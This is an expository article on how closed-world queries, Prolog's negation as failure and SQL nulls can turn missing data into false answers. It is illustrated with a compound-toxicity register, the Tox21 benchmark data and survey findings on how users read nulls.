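# Closed-world queries, missing data and negation as failure: how a formal query can turn "not recorded" into "false"

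## An absent record can mean "false" or "unknown"

A formal query is a question written in a language with exact rules, such as the database language SQL, so that a computer can work out the answer from stored data. The answer depends on the records in the data and on how the system treats missing ones. The closed-world assumption treats any unrecorded statement as false, while the open-world assumption treats it as unknown. Both are in everyday use. Errors arise when a system applies the closed-world assumption to incomplete data, because it then answers "no" when a record is merely missing.

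This happened to the data from the Tox21 Data Challenge, a contest held in 2014 and 2015 to predict which molecules would be active in twelve laboratory tests related to human toxicity. The laboratories had not run every test on every molecule, so about a third of the results are missing. In *Measuring AI Progress in Drug Discovery*, Ebner, Bartmann and colleagues (2025) traced what happened to the gaps when other researchers repackaged the data. MoleculeNet, a widely used collection of benchmarks, filled each gap with a zero. Because a zero also means "inactive", it included a separate mask showing which zeros were fillers. Therapeutics Data Commons, a later collection, kept the zeros but appears to have dropped the mask, so missing results now look like inactive ones.

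The counts that Ebner and colleagues give allow a rough estimate of the number of false entries. The MoleculeNet version has 7,823 molecules, which makes about 94,000 pairs of molecule and test, and some 16,000 of those pairs have no result. Among the pairs with a result, about 7.5% are active. If the untested pairs are active at the same rate, around 1,200 of them are wrongly recorded as inactive, and nobody can tell which ones.

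### Relations, facts and queries

Most organisations keep their data in tables. The theory of such tables is the relational model, which the computer scientist E. F. Codd introduced. In *The Relational Model*, Darwen explains a table through the sentence it abbreviates. For example, "Student S1, named Anne, is enrolled on course C1" is either true or false. Removing S1, Anne and C1 leaves a sentence with three blanks. Each row of the table fills those blanks to make one true statement, and a relation is the set of all rows that make the sentence true.

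*Database Theory* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) calls a single statement of this kind a fact and writes it as a relation name followed by its values, R(a₁, …, aₖ). A database is then a set of facts, and a query is a function that takes a database and returns a finite set of rows.

Under the same definition, a yes/no query, which database theorists call a Boolean query, asks for rows with no columns. Only one such row exists, the empty row, so the query has two possible outputs. A set containing the empty row counts as true, and an empty set counts as false. The definition has no third output for "the data do not settle this", so an empty result counts as false even when the answer is unknown.

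### A register of four compounds

Suppose a company keeps a register of its compounds and of the toxicity tests on them. There is one kind of test, and for simplicity it always gives the right result. A table named Compound lists the substances:

| compound |
|---|
| A |
| B |
| C |
| D |

A table named Test holds the results:

| compound | result |
|---|---|
| A | toxic |
| B | non-toxic |
| D | |

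Compound A is toxic, which gives the fact Toxic(A). B was tested and is not toxic. Nobody has tested C. D has a row in the Test table, but its result cell is still empty.

A chemist now asks which compounds have no toxic result. The query system takes the full list of compounds, A, B, C and D, from Compound. It then searches Test for compounds with the result "toxic" and finds only A. It removes A from the list and returns B, C and D.

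The query result describes the register correctly, since none of the three compounds has a toxic result in it. But it doesn't show whether C and D are safe to handle. Only B has passed a test, and C, D or both may be toxic. The query returns all three names in one column, with nothing to distinguish B from the others. A yes/no query has the same problem, because "Is there a toxic result?" returns false for both B and C.

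A request that sounds almost the same in English produces a different list. If the chemist asks for the rows of Test whose result differs from "toxic", SQL returns only B. C has no row in Test, and SQL excludes D because of the three-valued logic it applies to empty cells.

Darwen has a query with the same structure as the chemist's, but it looks for students who are not on any course. Boris has a row in the table of names and none in the table of enrolments, so the query returns him, and few people would object. A student normally gets onto a course when the university enters them in that table, so a missing entry is good evidence that the student is not enrolled. A compound's toxicity does not depend on an entry in a register, so a missing entry there is weaker evidence that the compound is not toxic.

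### Missing rows and missing values

The register has a missing row for C and a missing value for D. Anyone who reads down the result column will notice the blank beside D, but they can find the missing row for C only by comparing the Test table with the Compound table. If the company also had a compound E that no one had entered in either table, the register would contain no trace of it. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (2026) says that people typically cannot detect missing rows by examining the table, and need an outside source or a prior expectation of what the table should hold.

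The doctoral thesis *Query-driven Data Completeness Management* (2014) defines incompleteness by pairing the available database, Dᵃ, with an ideal database, Dⁱ, which describes the complete state of affairs. It requires that Dᵃ ⊆ Dⁱ, so every recorded fact is correct, but some correct facts may not be recorded. In the thesis's example, a school has two students, John and Mary, but the available database lacks the fact that Mary is a student. The ideal database is a theoretical device for reasoning about what is missing, and the school does not actually have it.

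It is also unclear what D's blank stands for. The test may still be running, a clerk may have lost the result, or the laboratory may have got a reading it could not interpret. For Darwen, every row in a relation must have a proper value in every column, so a row with a null, SQL's marker for a cell without a value, does not belong in one. Working databases do contain nulls, and people are tempted to fill them in. If somebody types "non-toxic" into D's cell to complete the form, the register contains what *A Catalog of Data Errors* calls a disguised missing value, an entry that represents missing data without looking like it. The zeros in the Tox21 data became disguised missing values once the mask was gone.

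Chemical regulators ask companies to give the reason for a gap. Under *Regulation (EC) No 1272/2008* (2008), the European law on the classification and labelling of chemicals, a company that classifies a substance in some hazard classes but not in others must indicate whether it lacked data, had inconclusive data, or had conclusive data that did not justify a classification. The European Chemicals Agency's manual *How to prepare a classification and labelling notification* (2023) adds two more options, for hazard classes that cannot apply to the substance and for classes that the company has not assessed. The form selects "data lacking" by default, so a company that leaves the field unchanged reports that it lacks data, not that the substance is safe.

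One entry in the agency's public inventory, ECHA's *Notified classification and labelling according to CLP criteria*, shows the benefit of recording a reason. The substance is not classified as a cause of cancer, and the stated reason is "data lacking", which puts it in the position of compound C. It is also not classified as a cause of mutations in germ cells, but there the reason is "data conclusive but not sufficient for classification", which puts it in the position of compound B. A query that used only the hazard codes would find the same blank in both cases. The reason field is still imprecise, since ECHA also tells companies to choose the "conclusive" option when the rules exempt a substance from one physical hazard class because it already belongs to another.

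### The closed-world and open-world assumptions

Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, gave the two conventions exact definitions. Start with a database that contains facts and perhaps rules. Under the open-world assumption, an answer counts only if someone can prove it from those facts and rules alone. Under the closed-world assumption, the database first gets larger: for every fact P(t) that has no proof, one adds its negation, ¬P(t). The answers are whatever follows from the enlarged database. The definition refers to proofs because rules can yield facts that nobody typed in. Given the rule that all flights from Boston to Los Angeles serve meals, a system can derive that a particular Boston flight does so. (With some kinds of rule the added negations contradict the database, a problem that Reiter also studied.)

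Reiter illustrates the difference with four teachers, three students and four recorded facts about who teaches whom. Two of the teachers are recorded as teaching a certain student. If we ask who does not teach that student, the open reading returns nobody, because the database contains no negative facts that would prove it of any teacher. The closed reading returns the other two teachers, which is the answer anyone at the school would expect.

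The compound register records a negative toxicity result for B, so the open reading can return B when the query is for compounds that are not toxic. The closed reading starts from Toxic(A), the only positive fact about toxicity, adds ¬Toxic(B), ¬Toxic(C) and ¬Toxic(D), and returns B, C and D.

The closed reading also removes any sign of doubt. An open-world answer can be indefinite. For example, if the data establish only that a person is in one of two cities, the answer is that the person is in one or the other. Reiter proved that closed-world answers are always definite. The closed reading adds the negation of every fact that can't be proved, so the answer about C looks as firm as the answer about B.

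### Why timetables and payrolls use the closed reading

Negative facts are far too numerous to store. In Reiter's school example, four teachers and three students make twelve teacher-student pairs, so four positive facts leave eight negative ones. An airline with 500 flights and 100 cities has 500 × 100 × 99 = 4,950,000 possible statements of the form "flight f goes from city x to city y". If each flight has one route, only 500 of these are true. The airline would have to store the other 4,949,500 as negative facts, and one new city would add 100,000 more.

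Query languages have the same problem with their results. Darwen notes that the relation for "it is not the case that this student has this name" would contain every combination of student and name that isn't in the table, which is too many to compute. The relational algebra therefore has no "not" that works on its own. It has an operation that takes a given list and removes the rows that have a match elsewhere, as the chemist's query did with Compound.

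People also find it easier to list what is true and leave out what is false. In an example from *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, a section of an online AI textbook at artint.info, the user of an electrical diagnosis system reports which switches are up and which circuit breakers are broken. The system concludes that the other switches are down and the other breakers work.

The open-world assumption would make many such systems useless. Reiter imagines searching an airline's database for an entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, finding none, and concluding that it does not. Under the open-world assumption, the missing entry would not justify that conclusion, and a traveller could not use a timetable to rule out a flight.

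People want the closed reading for its savings, but it is correct only if the list is complete. Reiter says that it presumes total knowledge of the domain, and that uncertainty about whether one teacher teaches one student would be enough to rule it out. Reiter also thought that most applications met this condition, which is reasonable for timetables and payrolls. An airline decides which flights it runs and then publishes the list. An employer pays people from the payroll, and an employee who is missing from it will complain at the end of the month. In both cases someone is responsible for keeping the list complete, and omissions are noticed quickly.

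People who collect data about a world they do not control can rarely guarantee that the data are complete. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) reports that Freebase, a large collaborative database of general facts, lacked a place of birth for 71% of the people in it. Everyone was born somewhere, so the closed reading gives a false answer for all of those people. RDF, a standard format for publishing data on the web, therefore makes the open-world assumption. The compound register is more like Freebase than a payroll, because chemists learn about toxicity one test at a time and no one can vouch that they have found every toxic compound.

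This matters for AI because some designs would let people query a learned world model, a component that represents how the world might be and assigns probabilities to statements about it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes queries written as logical statements, in natural or formal language, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a newer predictor that draws on both natural and artificial languages. Nobody can guarantee that such a model's beliefs are complete the way an airline can guarantee that its timetable is, so a "no" based only on something's absence from the model deserves no more trust than the register's answer about compound C.

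## Negation as failure: inferring "no" from a failed search

Reiter's closed-world assumption adds the negation of every fact that has no proof, but it doesn't include a method for finding out that there is no proof. The usual method is to search for one. Negation as failure means concluding "not p" when a search for a proof of p ends without finding one. It is the standard treatment of "not" in Prolog, a programming language in which a program is a list of facts and rules, and a query is a statement that the system tries to prove from them.

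### Searching for a toxic result

Written as a Prolog program, the compound register has the facts compound(A), compound(B), compound(C), compound(D) and toxic(A). Facts and rules of this kind cannot have a negative conclusion, so the program has no direct way to state that B is not toxic. The company adds one rule:

safe(x) if compound(x) and not toxic(x)

If the chemist enters the query safe(C), the system goes through these steps:

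1. It finds the rule for safe, puts C in place of x, and now has two conditions to establish, compound(C) and not toxic(C).
2. It finds compound(C) among the facts.
3. For not toxic(C), it sets the main proof aside and starts a separate proof of toxic(C).
4. The only entry about toxicity is toxic(A), which does not match. There is nothing else to try, so the separate proof fails.
5. Because that proof failed, not toxic(C) succeeds. Both conditions now hold, and the system answers yes.

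For compound A, the separate proof succeeds at step 4, so not toxic(A) fails and A does not count as safe. The proofs of safe(B) and safe(D) follow the same steps as the proof of safe(C). The proofs for B and C differ only in the letter, even though B has passed a test and C has not.

Adding rules gives the system more to search. Suppose the company adds that a compound is toxic if the body turns it into something toxic: toxic(x) if turns_into(x, y) and toxic(y). Before the search for toxic(C) can fail, the system must also look for anything that C turns into. If the register has no such entries, the search fails as before, but the answer "safe" now depends on both the list of toxic compounds and the list of what compounds turn into being complete.

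Suppose the laboratory then tests C, finds it toxic, and adds toxic(C). Step 4 now succeeds, and the system no longer concludes that C is safe. Ordinary logic is monotonic, meaning that whatever follows from some premises still follows when more are added. Negation as failure is non-monotonic, because a new fact can remove an old conclusion. Removing a fact can also create a conclusion. If the laboratory withdraws its result for A because the sample was contaminated, and someone deletes toxic(A), the system will conclude that A is safe.

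The survey *Logic Programming and Negation* (Apt and Bol, 1994) separates two uses of non-monotonic reasoning. In some cases, such as a timetable, the information is complete. In others, people jump to a conclusion from incomplete information and expect to withdraw it if they learn more. In the survey's example, we presume that Tweety, a bird, flies until we learn that Tweety is a penguin. The company's rule has the form of a timetable lookup, but its conclusions about C and D are guesses like the one about Tweety.

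### Clark's completion

In *Negation as Failure*, Clark (1978) justified the method by showing that every negation it yields follows, by ordinary logic, from a strengthened version of the program called its completion. The completion combines everything the program states about a relation and changes "if" to "if and only if", so that the relation can hold in no other way.

In the register without the turns_into rule, the fact toxic(A) is the same as the rule "toxic(x) if x = A". Because this is the only entry about toxicity, the completion replaces it with "toxic(x) if and only if x = A". Clark also adds axioms under which different names stand for different things, so C ≠ A and therefore C is not toxic. Under the completion, a relation with no facts or rules is false for everything.

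The completion states the company's assumption that A is the only toxic substance. No chemist would accept that. Clark's result guarantees that the search's answers follow from the completion, but not that the completion is true. The axioms about names can also be false. If the register lists one chemical under two names and records the toxic result under only one, the system will report the chemical as safe under the other.

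Negation as failure also needs a definition of a failed search. According to Apt and Bol, no algorithm can decide in general whether a fact has a proof, even for programs without "not". Clark therefore used a condition that a computer can check, called finite failure, which requires the search to end with every branch a dead end. Jaffar et al. (1983), in *Completeness of the Negation as Failure Rule*, proved the converse of his result for programs made of Horn clauses, which are facts and rules with at most one conclusion and no "not" among the conditions. If the completion of such a program implies that a fact is false, then a search for that fact can fail in finite time.

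Finite failure and Reiter's assumption give different results for the rule "p if p". Nothing proves p, so Reiter's assumption adds "not p". Prolog tries to prove p by proving p, so it never stops. The completion is "p if and only if p", which is true whether p is true or false. The textbook at artint.info regards the lack of an answer as correct here, because "not p" does not follow from the completion.

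Realistic data can contain the same circle. Suppose C and D turn into each other in the body, and the register records this along with the turns_into rule. To prove toxic(C), the system tries toxic(D), which sends it back to toxic(C), and the search never ends. The completion implies only that C and D are both toxic or both non-toxic, while Reiter's assumption makes both non-toxic. For a safety register, the endless search is less harmful than concluding that both are non-toxic, because nobody will mistake a program that hangs for a clean result.

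### A negated condition with an open variable

The company's rule puts compound(x) before not toxic(x). The order of conditions makes no difference in logic, so a programmer might well write safe(x) if not toxic(x) and compound(x). This version still works for a query about one named compound. But if the chemist asks for all the safe compounds, x has no value when Prolog reaches not toxic(x). Prolog then looks for any x that makes toxic(x) true and finds A, so the negated condition fails. The query returns no safe compounds, even though Prolog confirms B, C and D when the chemist enters them one at a time.

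Apt and Bol show the fault in a two-line program in which 0 is zero and a number is positive if it is not zero. Most Prolog systems answer "no" to the query whether anything is positive, but "yes" to the query whether a particular number other than 0 is positive. The completion of this program gives the right answer, so the error comes from the way Prolog searches.

The mistake in the compounds example is at least a cautious one. It would not be cautious if the register stored passes and had the rule needs_test(x) if not passed(x) and compound(x). B has passed, so the proof of passed(x) succeeds, the negation fails, and Prolog reports that no compound needs a test.

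Clark's remedy was to evaluate a negated condition only when it contains no open variables. Some versions of Prolog do this by postponing such conditions until the variables have values. The system can still be left with only negated conditions that contain open variables, which logic programmers call floundering. No algorithm can predict floundering in every case, but requiring every variable in a rule or query to occur in at least one condition without "not" prevents it. The condition compound(x) meets this requirement, and does the same job as the list of compounds from which the database query in the previous section removed A.

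Another remedy is constructive negation, which Apt and Bol credit to Chan. It lets a negated condition produce an answer, such as "x is anything other than 0". Applied to not toxic(x), it would return "x is anything other than A", which would at least show the chemist that the system treats everything except A as not toxic.

### "C or D is toxic"

Suppose the laboratory tests a mixture of C and D and finds it toxic. If neither compound alters the other's effect, at least one must be toxic, so the company records "toxic(C) or toxic(D)". There is no proof of either toxic(C) or toxic(D), so the closed-world assumption adds the negation of each. Together these contradict the recorded statement. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so the database now supports any answer.

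Reiter pointed out this problem himself, and proved that it never occurs in a consistent database made of Horn clauses. Facts and simple rules such as "all flights from Boston to Los Angeles serve meals" are Horn clauses, while "toxic(C) or toxic(D)" is not, because it has two positive parts. He knew of no exact test for which other databases avoid the problem.

Consistency is a weak guarantee, however. Without the mixture result, the register is a Horn database, and its closed-world answers about C and D are consistent but unfounded. Reiter also proved that purely negative statements do not affect closed-world answers in a consistent Horn database. The company could therefore delete the negative result for B, its only evidence that any compound is safe, without changing any answer.

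Minker proposed a weaker rule in 1982, the generalised closed-world assumption. Suchenek and Sunderraman (1990), in *On Negative Information in Deductive Databases*, explain it through minimal models. A model is a complete list of true facts that fits the database, and it is minimal if removing any fact would break the fit. After the mixture test there are two minimal models, one in which A and C are toxic and one in which A and D are. Minker's rule adds "not p" only if p is false in every minimal model, so it adds neither "C is not toxic" nor "D is not toxic". One can check this without listing the models, by adding the negation and seeing whether any new positive statement follows. Adding "C is not toxic" would prove that D is toxic, so the rule does not allow it.

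This removes the contradiction, but it helps only with compounds that the data already identify as possibly toxic. If the list also contained an untested compound E that was not in the mixture, E would be non-toxic in both minimal models, so Minker's rule would declare it non-toxic. Neither minimal model makes both C and D toxic, although the test result allows it. Minker's rule adds only negations of single facts, so it does not conclude that at most one of them is toxic, but a stronger version by Suchenek does.

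### Rules that depend on each other's failure

Prolog does not allow "or" in a conclusion, so a programmer who wants to record the mixture result, "toxic(C) or toxic(D)", has to write it as a rule, either toxic(C) if not toxic(D) or toxic(D) if not toxic(C). In ordinary logic both rules are equivalent to the original statement, but under negation as failure they give opposite answers. With only the first rule, the search for toxic(D) fails, so the program answers that C is toxic and D is safe. With only the second, it answers that D is toxic and C is safe. In an example from Suchenek and Sunderraman, a program records that Pat is a parent of Gary but has no information about Pat's sex. With the rule that a parent who is not the mother is the father, it answers that Pat is the father. With the rule that a parent who is not the father is the mother, it answers that Pat is not the father.

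It seems fairer to include both rules, which in general form are "p if not q" and "q if not p". Prolog then loops, and the completion implies only that exactly one of p and q is true. Logicians have two well-known ways to give such programs a meaning.

The stable model semantics, which Gelfond and Lifschitz introduced in 1988, tests a guess about which facts are true. With the rules "p if not q" and "q if not p", one guess is that only p is true. The test first deletes every rule with a "not" condition that the guess contradicts, which removes "q if not p". It then drops the "not" conditions from the remaining rules, which turns "p if not q" into the plain fact p. The guess is a stable model if the resulting program yields exactly the facts guessed to be true, as it does here. By symmetry, the guess that only q is true is also a stable model. The guess that neither is true fails because both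 rules remain and yield p and q. The guess that both are true fails because both rules are deleted, so neither fact can be derived.

When there are several stable models, a query needs a rule for what counts as a yes. *Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well language models follow different readings of "not", defines the two usual rules. Credulous reasoning accepts whatever is true in at least one stable model, and sceptical reasoning accepts only what is true in all of them. For the mixture, "C is toxic" gets a credulous yes and a sceptical no. "C is safe" also gets a sceptical no, so a chemist who enters only one of the two queries could easily take the no to mean that the other statement is true.

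The other approach is the well-founded semantics, which has a third truth value, "undefined". The same delete-and-simplify procedure can find an upper and a lower limit on what is true. If we assume that nothing is true, the procedure keeps both rules and we get p and q, which is the most that could be true. If we assume that both are true, it deletes both rules and we get nothing, which is the least. A fact within the lower limit is true, a fact outside the upper limit is false, and anything in between is undefined, as p and q are here. In longer programs, the procedure repeats until the limits stop changing.

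The treatments differ on three small programs:

| Program | Completion | Prolog | Stable models | Well-founded semantics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p if p | no verdict | loops | one, with p false | p is false |
| p if not q; q if not p | exactly one is true | loops | two, {p} and {q} | both undefined |
| p if not p | contradiction | loops | none | p is undefined |

The difference on "p if p" fits the description in *On systematic construction of correct logic programs* (Drabent, 2025), where negation means finite failure under the three-valued completion and possibly infinite failure under the well-founded semantics. The search for p loops forever, so it never fails in Clark's sense, but the well-founded semantics counts it as a failure and makes p false.

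A sceptical query returns yes if a statement is true in every stable model, so if a program has no stable models, it returns yes for any statement. Bao and colleagues use three rules in a ring, "b if not c", "c if not d" and "d if not b", together with "a if b". No guess about which statements are true reproduces itself under these rules, so the program has no stable models and a sceptical query about a returns yes. A system that does not check for this case will give a firm yes without support from any stable model.

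The well-founded semantics uses "undefined" only for facts involved in circular rules, not for every fact we don't know. SQL's third truth value, by contrast, comes from empty cells. In the original register, no fact or rule supports toxic(C) and it is not part of a circle, so it is false under the well-founded semantics and in the only stable model. Both approaches repair the logic of "not" but still assume that what the program cannot support is false.

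### Strong negation

A language needs a second kind of "not" to distinguish "false" from "unproved". *Revisiting Explicit Negation in Answer Set Programming* (2019) traces it to Gelfond and Lifschitz, who found in 1991 that stable models needed a way to represent explicit falsity. Strong negation, written ¬p, explicitly states that p is false, and it needs its own evidence. A program can establish ¬toxic(B) only by stating it as a fact or deriving it from a rule with a conclusion of that form.

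The standard illustration is a school bus at a railway crossing. Schweimeier and Schroeder (2003), in *A Parameterised Hierarchy of Argumentation Semantics for Extended Logic Programming*, credit it to John McCarthy and say it was first published in a 1990 paper by Gelfond and Lifschitz. The bus may cross if no train is approaching. With negation as failure, the rule is "cross if not train". If something blocks the driver's view, the driver has no evidence of a train, so the condition succeeds and the bus crosses. With strong negation, the rule is "cross if ¬train", and the bus crosses only if there is positive evidence that the track is clear. *Modeling and Reasoning in Event Calculus using Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (2021) adds the case of a crossing with sensors, where the lack of a signal may mean either no train or broken sensors.

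Using both negations together allows a third course of action. *On Strong and Default Negation in Logic Program Updates (Extended Version)* (2014) has three rules: cross if ¬train, wait if train, and listen if neither has been established. The same pattern works for the register once it contains ¬toxic(B) as a fact:

- safe(x) if compound(x) and ¬toxic(x)
- to_test(x) if compound(x) and not toxic(x) and not ¬toxic(x)

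Now only B is safe, and C and D go on the list for testing. If the laboratory withdraws its result for A and someone deletes toxic(A), A also goes on that list instead of becoming safe. The 2014 paper similarly says that someone at the crossing who no longer has evidence of a train should go back to listening. If they recorded ¬train instead, they would cross the tracks, possibly in front of another train.

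A simpler precaution is to choose which relation to store. Suchenek and Sunderraman discuss a database that could list either delayed orders or on-time ones, and they recommend listing whichever are rarer, to save space. But the choice also determines whether an order that someone forgot to enter is inferred to be delayed or on time. If the company lists compounds that have passed the test, and allows only those, a missing entry leads to an unnecessary test rather than the use of an unsafe compound. Unlike strong negation, this approach doesn't distinguish a compound that failed from one that nobody has tested.

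Strong negation also lets a programmer apply the closed-world assumption to one relation at a time. The company knows exactly what is in its storeroom, so it can reasonably add ¬in_stock(x) if compound(x) and not in_stock(x). Any compound missing from the stock list is then out of stock, while toxicity is still unknown where it isn't recorded. The same rule with toxic in place of in_stock would bring back the old answers for C and D, but the assumption would be written in the program, where a colleague could read it and object.

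The rule can have further conditions. In Schweimeier and Schroeder's version of the crossing, the driver may conclude ¬train from seeing no train, but only if the driver is wearing glasses. For the register, the corresponding condition is a completed test. Suppose the laboratory reports only toxic results but keeps a log of every test it has finished. The company can then add the rule ¬toxic(x) if test_finished(x) and not toxic(x). This rule covers B but not C or D, which have no finished test. It would still wrongly give ¬toxic if a toxic result got lost on its way to the register. Database researchers similarly use completeness statements to declare that the data contain every true fact of a stated kind.

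## SQL nulls and the third truth value

The Prolog version of the register does not distinguish C from D, but SQL does. SQL applies the closed-world assumption to C's missing row and handles D's null result with a third truth value, "unknown". It treats unknown and false differently when evaluating a condition, though they often have the same effect on the final answer.

### How a null makes a row disappear

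To find the toxic compounds, the chemist can enter this query:

`SELECT compound FROM Test WHERE result = 'toxic'`

The WHERE condition filters rows one at a time. The comparison is true for A and false for B. D's result is null, and in SQL any comparison with a null gives unknown. This makes sense if a null stands for a real value that nobody has recorded, because if we don't know D's result, we don't know whether it equals "toxic".

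A condition can also contain AND, OR and NOT, so SQL needs rules for combining unknown with the other truth values. It takes them from the three-valued logic of the logician Stephen Kleene:

| AND | true | false | unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | unknown |
| false | false | false | false |
| unknown | unknown | false | unknown |

| OR | true | false | unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
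| true | true | true | true |
| false | true | false | unknown |
| unknown | true | unknown | unknown |

| p | NOT p |
|---|---|
| true | false |
| false | true |
| unknown | unknown |

The truth-table entries follow from treating unknown as a value that could be either true or false. "False AND unknown" is false because it would be false in both cases. "True AND unknown" is unknown because it could be true or false.

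WHERE keeps only the rows for which the condition is true, so the query returns A and leaves out D. If the chemist asks for the opposite, with WHERE NOT (result = 'toxic'), the condition for D is again unknown, so this query returns only B and D appears in neither list. Darwen (2012), in *How To Handle Missing Information Without Using NULL*, makes the general point that the rows that meet a condition and the rows that meet its negation do not always add up to the whole table.

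Even a single query for compounds that are toxic or not toxic leaves out D. Every compound is one or the other, but the OR table gives unknown for two unknowns, even when both come from the same cell. *No More Nulls!* (Wang, 2023) gives a shorter example, in which a query for the rows where x equals x drops every row where x is null.

The same thing happens when a query matches rows with each other. *How Can We Shrink the Family of Test Databases?* (Sternbach and Cohen, 2026) uses a family tree in which Alice is Bob's parent and Alice's own parent is unknown. One query returns the parent-child pairs in which the child also has a child, including (null, Alice). A second query matches each parent-child pair with any pair that has the same parent, including itself. On complete data, the second query returns every parent-child pair, including all those the first returns. Here it misses (null,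 Alice), because it has to match Alice's unknown parent with itself.

To find D, the chemist has to ask for the rows where "result IS NULL", a test that is always true or false.

### WHERE rejects unknown and constraints accept it

For D, whose result is missing, SQL evaluates result = 'toxic' as unknown, not false. If the condition were false, its negation would be true, and the query for compounds that are not toxic would return D. SQL loses the distinction at the last step, when WHERE discards rows whose condition is unknown along with those whose condition is false.

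Constraints, the rules a database enforces on its data, treat unknown in the opposite way from queries. SQL counts a constraint as satisfied unless it evaluates to false, as *SQL Nulls and Two-Valued Logic* (Libkin and Peterfreund, 2023) explains. Suppose the company has a table called Cleared, for compounds that staff may handle, with the constraint CHECK (result = 'non-toxic'). If somebody enters D with a null result, the check evaluates to unknown and the database accepts the row. A query for everything in Cleared then returns D, but adding the same condition as WHERE result = 'non-toxic' excludes it. The company can prevent this by declaring the column NOT NULL, so that the database rejects any row with a null result.

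A program that chooses between two branches also treats unknown as false. Darwen's example prints "Yes" if X = Y and "No" otherwise. The company's labelling program might print "hazard" if result = 'toxic' and "no hazard" otherwise, which labels D "no hazard". The programmer could equally have written "no hazard" if NOT (result = 'toxic') and "hazard" otherwise. Both versions print the same labels for A and B, but the second prints "hazard" for D.

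### Missing rows count as false

Unknown arises only from comparisons. In *Do We Need Many-valued Logics for Incomplete Information?*, Console, Guagliardo and Libkin (2019) describe SQL's logic as a mixture in which a comparison involving a null is unknown, but whether a table contains a given row is always true or false. SQL therefore applies the closed-world assumption to C's missing row.

A missing row and a null can lead to the same answer when the chemist asks which compounds have no toxic result. One way to write this in SQL is to select each compound in the Compound table and use NOT EXISTS to check that Test has no row for it with the result "toxic". C has no row in Test, so the subquery returns nothing, EXISTS is false and NOT EXISTS is true. D has a row, but its result is null, so comparing it with "toxic" gives unknown and WHERE discards the row. The subquery again returns nothing,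 so EXISTS is false rather than unknown, and NOT EXISTS is true. The query returns B, C and D.

### Three ways to write "in R but not in S"

Programmers can write a query for the values that are in one table but not in another in several ways, and most would expect the same result from each. *Time to Move on* (Aref, Libkin and Martens, 2026) compares three of these ways on two tables, R and S, which each have a single column named A. R contains 1 and a null, and S contains only a null.

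- `SELECT A FROM R WHERE A NOT IN (SELECT A FROM S)` returns nothing. For the value 1, SQL compares 1 with the null in S and gets unknown, and NOT leaves it unknown. For the null in R, it compares null with null and also gets unknown. WHERE discards both rows.
- `SELECT A FROM R WHERE NOT EXISTS (SELECT * FROM S WHERE S.A = R.A)` returns all of R, the value 1 and the null. The comparisons are again unknown, but now they are inside the inner query, which comes back empty both times. NOT EXISTS is therefore true for both rows.
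- `SELECT A FROM R EXCEPT SELECT A FROM S` returns 1. Set operations such as EXCEPT treat a null as an ordinary symbol that equals itself, so the null in S cancels the null in R.

If the null in S stands for an unknown value, that value could be 1, and then 1 would be in both tables. Of the three results, only the empty one from NOT IN is safe in every case.

That caution can make NOT IN useless, however. Suppose the laboratory's list of toxic samples contains A and a null for a sample that lost its label. The chemist asks which compounds are NOT IN this list. For B, C and D, the comparison with A is false and the comparison with the null is unknown. "False OR unknown" is unknown, and so is its negation, so the query returns nothing. The NOT EXISTS version returns B, C and D, even though any of them might be the unlabelled sample.

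### Totals and averages skip nulls

Suppose Test has another column for the percentage of cells that died in each test. A has 70, B has 10, and D has a null. COUNT(*) counts rows and gives 3, while a COUNT of the new column skips the null and gives 2. SUM and AVG also skip the null, so SUM gives 80 and AVG gives 80 / 2 = 40.

AVG leaves D out of both the total and the count. Treating D as zero would instead give about 27. The result, 40, is the true average of the three only if D's value is also 40. If D's value is 100, the true average is 60.

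Percentages have a similar problem. One compound has a toxic result, which is half of the tests with a result, a third of the rows in Test, and a quarter of the compounds in the register. All three figures are correct, but a query that returns only the percentage doesn't show which denominator it used.

SQL handles nulls differently when adding values within a row and when summing a column. The result of 30 + NULL is null, but SUM skips nulls, so the SUM of 30 and a null is 30. As Darwen points out, adding two column totals can therefore give a different figure from adding up the row totals. In a table with the rows (10, 5) and (20, NULL), the column totals are 30 and 5, which add up to 35. The row totals are 15 and null, and their SUM is 15.

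SQL also returns a null for the sum of no numbers. If the company adds up its spending on tests for a month in which it ordered none, it gets a null instead of zero, so a known amount looks like missing data. Codd, who invented the relational model, called this a blunder in *The Relational Model for Database Management* (1990), but denied that it was a reason to reject his approach to missing information.

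### What people mean by a null

SQL's rules for comparisons assume that a null stands for a real value that nobody has recorded. To find out whether database users see it that way, Toussaint, Guagliardo and colleagues (2022), in *Troubles with Nulls, Views from the Users*, ran an online survey for four months. They recruited people through mailing lists, Reddit and Slack. Of the 175 who took part, about three quarters were practitioners and the rest academics, and 94 completed the survey. More than 80% came across nulls often or regularly. Participants could choose several meanings:

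| Meaning of a null | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| The value does not exist, or the field does not apply | over 85% |
| Nothing is known about the value | over 60% |
| A value exists but is unknown | nearly 40% |
| The data are dirty, or there is a bug | nearly 35% |
| The value is a known constant | nearly 20% |

The sample was small and self-selected, so the exact shares may not hold for database users in general. But the answers varied widely, with 23 different combinations of meanings. The reading behind SQL's comparison rule came third. The rule doesn't suit the most popular reading, under which the test could not apply to D and the answer to "does D have a toxic result?" would be "no". *Relational Algebra and Calculus with SQL Null Values* (2022) also concludes from the results of two SQL queries that SQL's nulls do not behave like unknown values.

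Toussaint and colleagues then showed participants small tables and queries, and asked them to build the answers they wanted. For each query without negation, more than 90% agreed with SQL. For a NOT IN query, only about 15% did, and almost everyone else wanted more rows. About 78% were satisfied with NOT EXISTS. Most users therefore preferred the form that can turn an unknown into a "no", which they may find more natural but which isn't safer for that reason.

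The researchers used statistical tests and machine-learning models to check whether people who read a null as "does not apply" want different answers from people who read it as "unknown". The models received each person's background and preferred meanings, but they predicted agreement with SQL no better than always guessing the most common response.

### Codd's marks and Date's objection

Because a null can have several meanings, Codd's 1990 version of the relational model uses two markers for missing data. An A-mark means that a value is applicable but missing, such as a salary that exists but is not in the database. An I-mark means that the column does not apply, as with the bonus column for an employee who isn't eligible for one. The two marks lead to a logic with four truth values: true, false and one for each mark.

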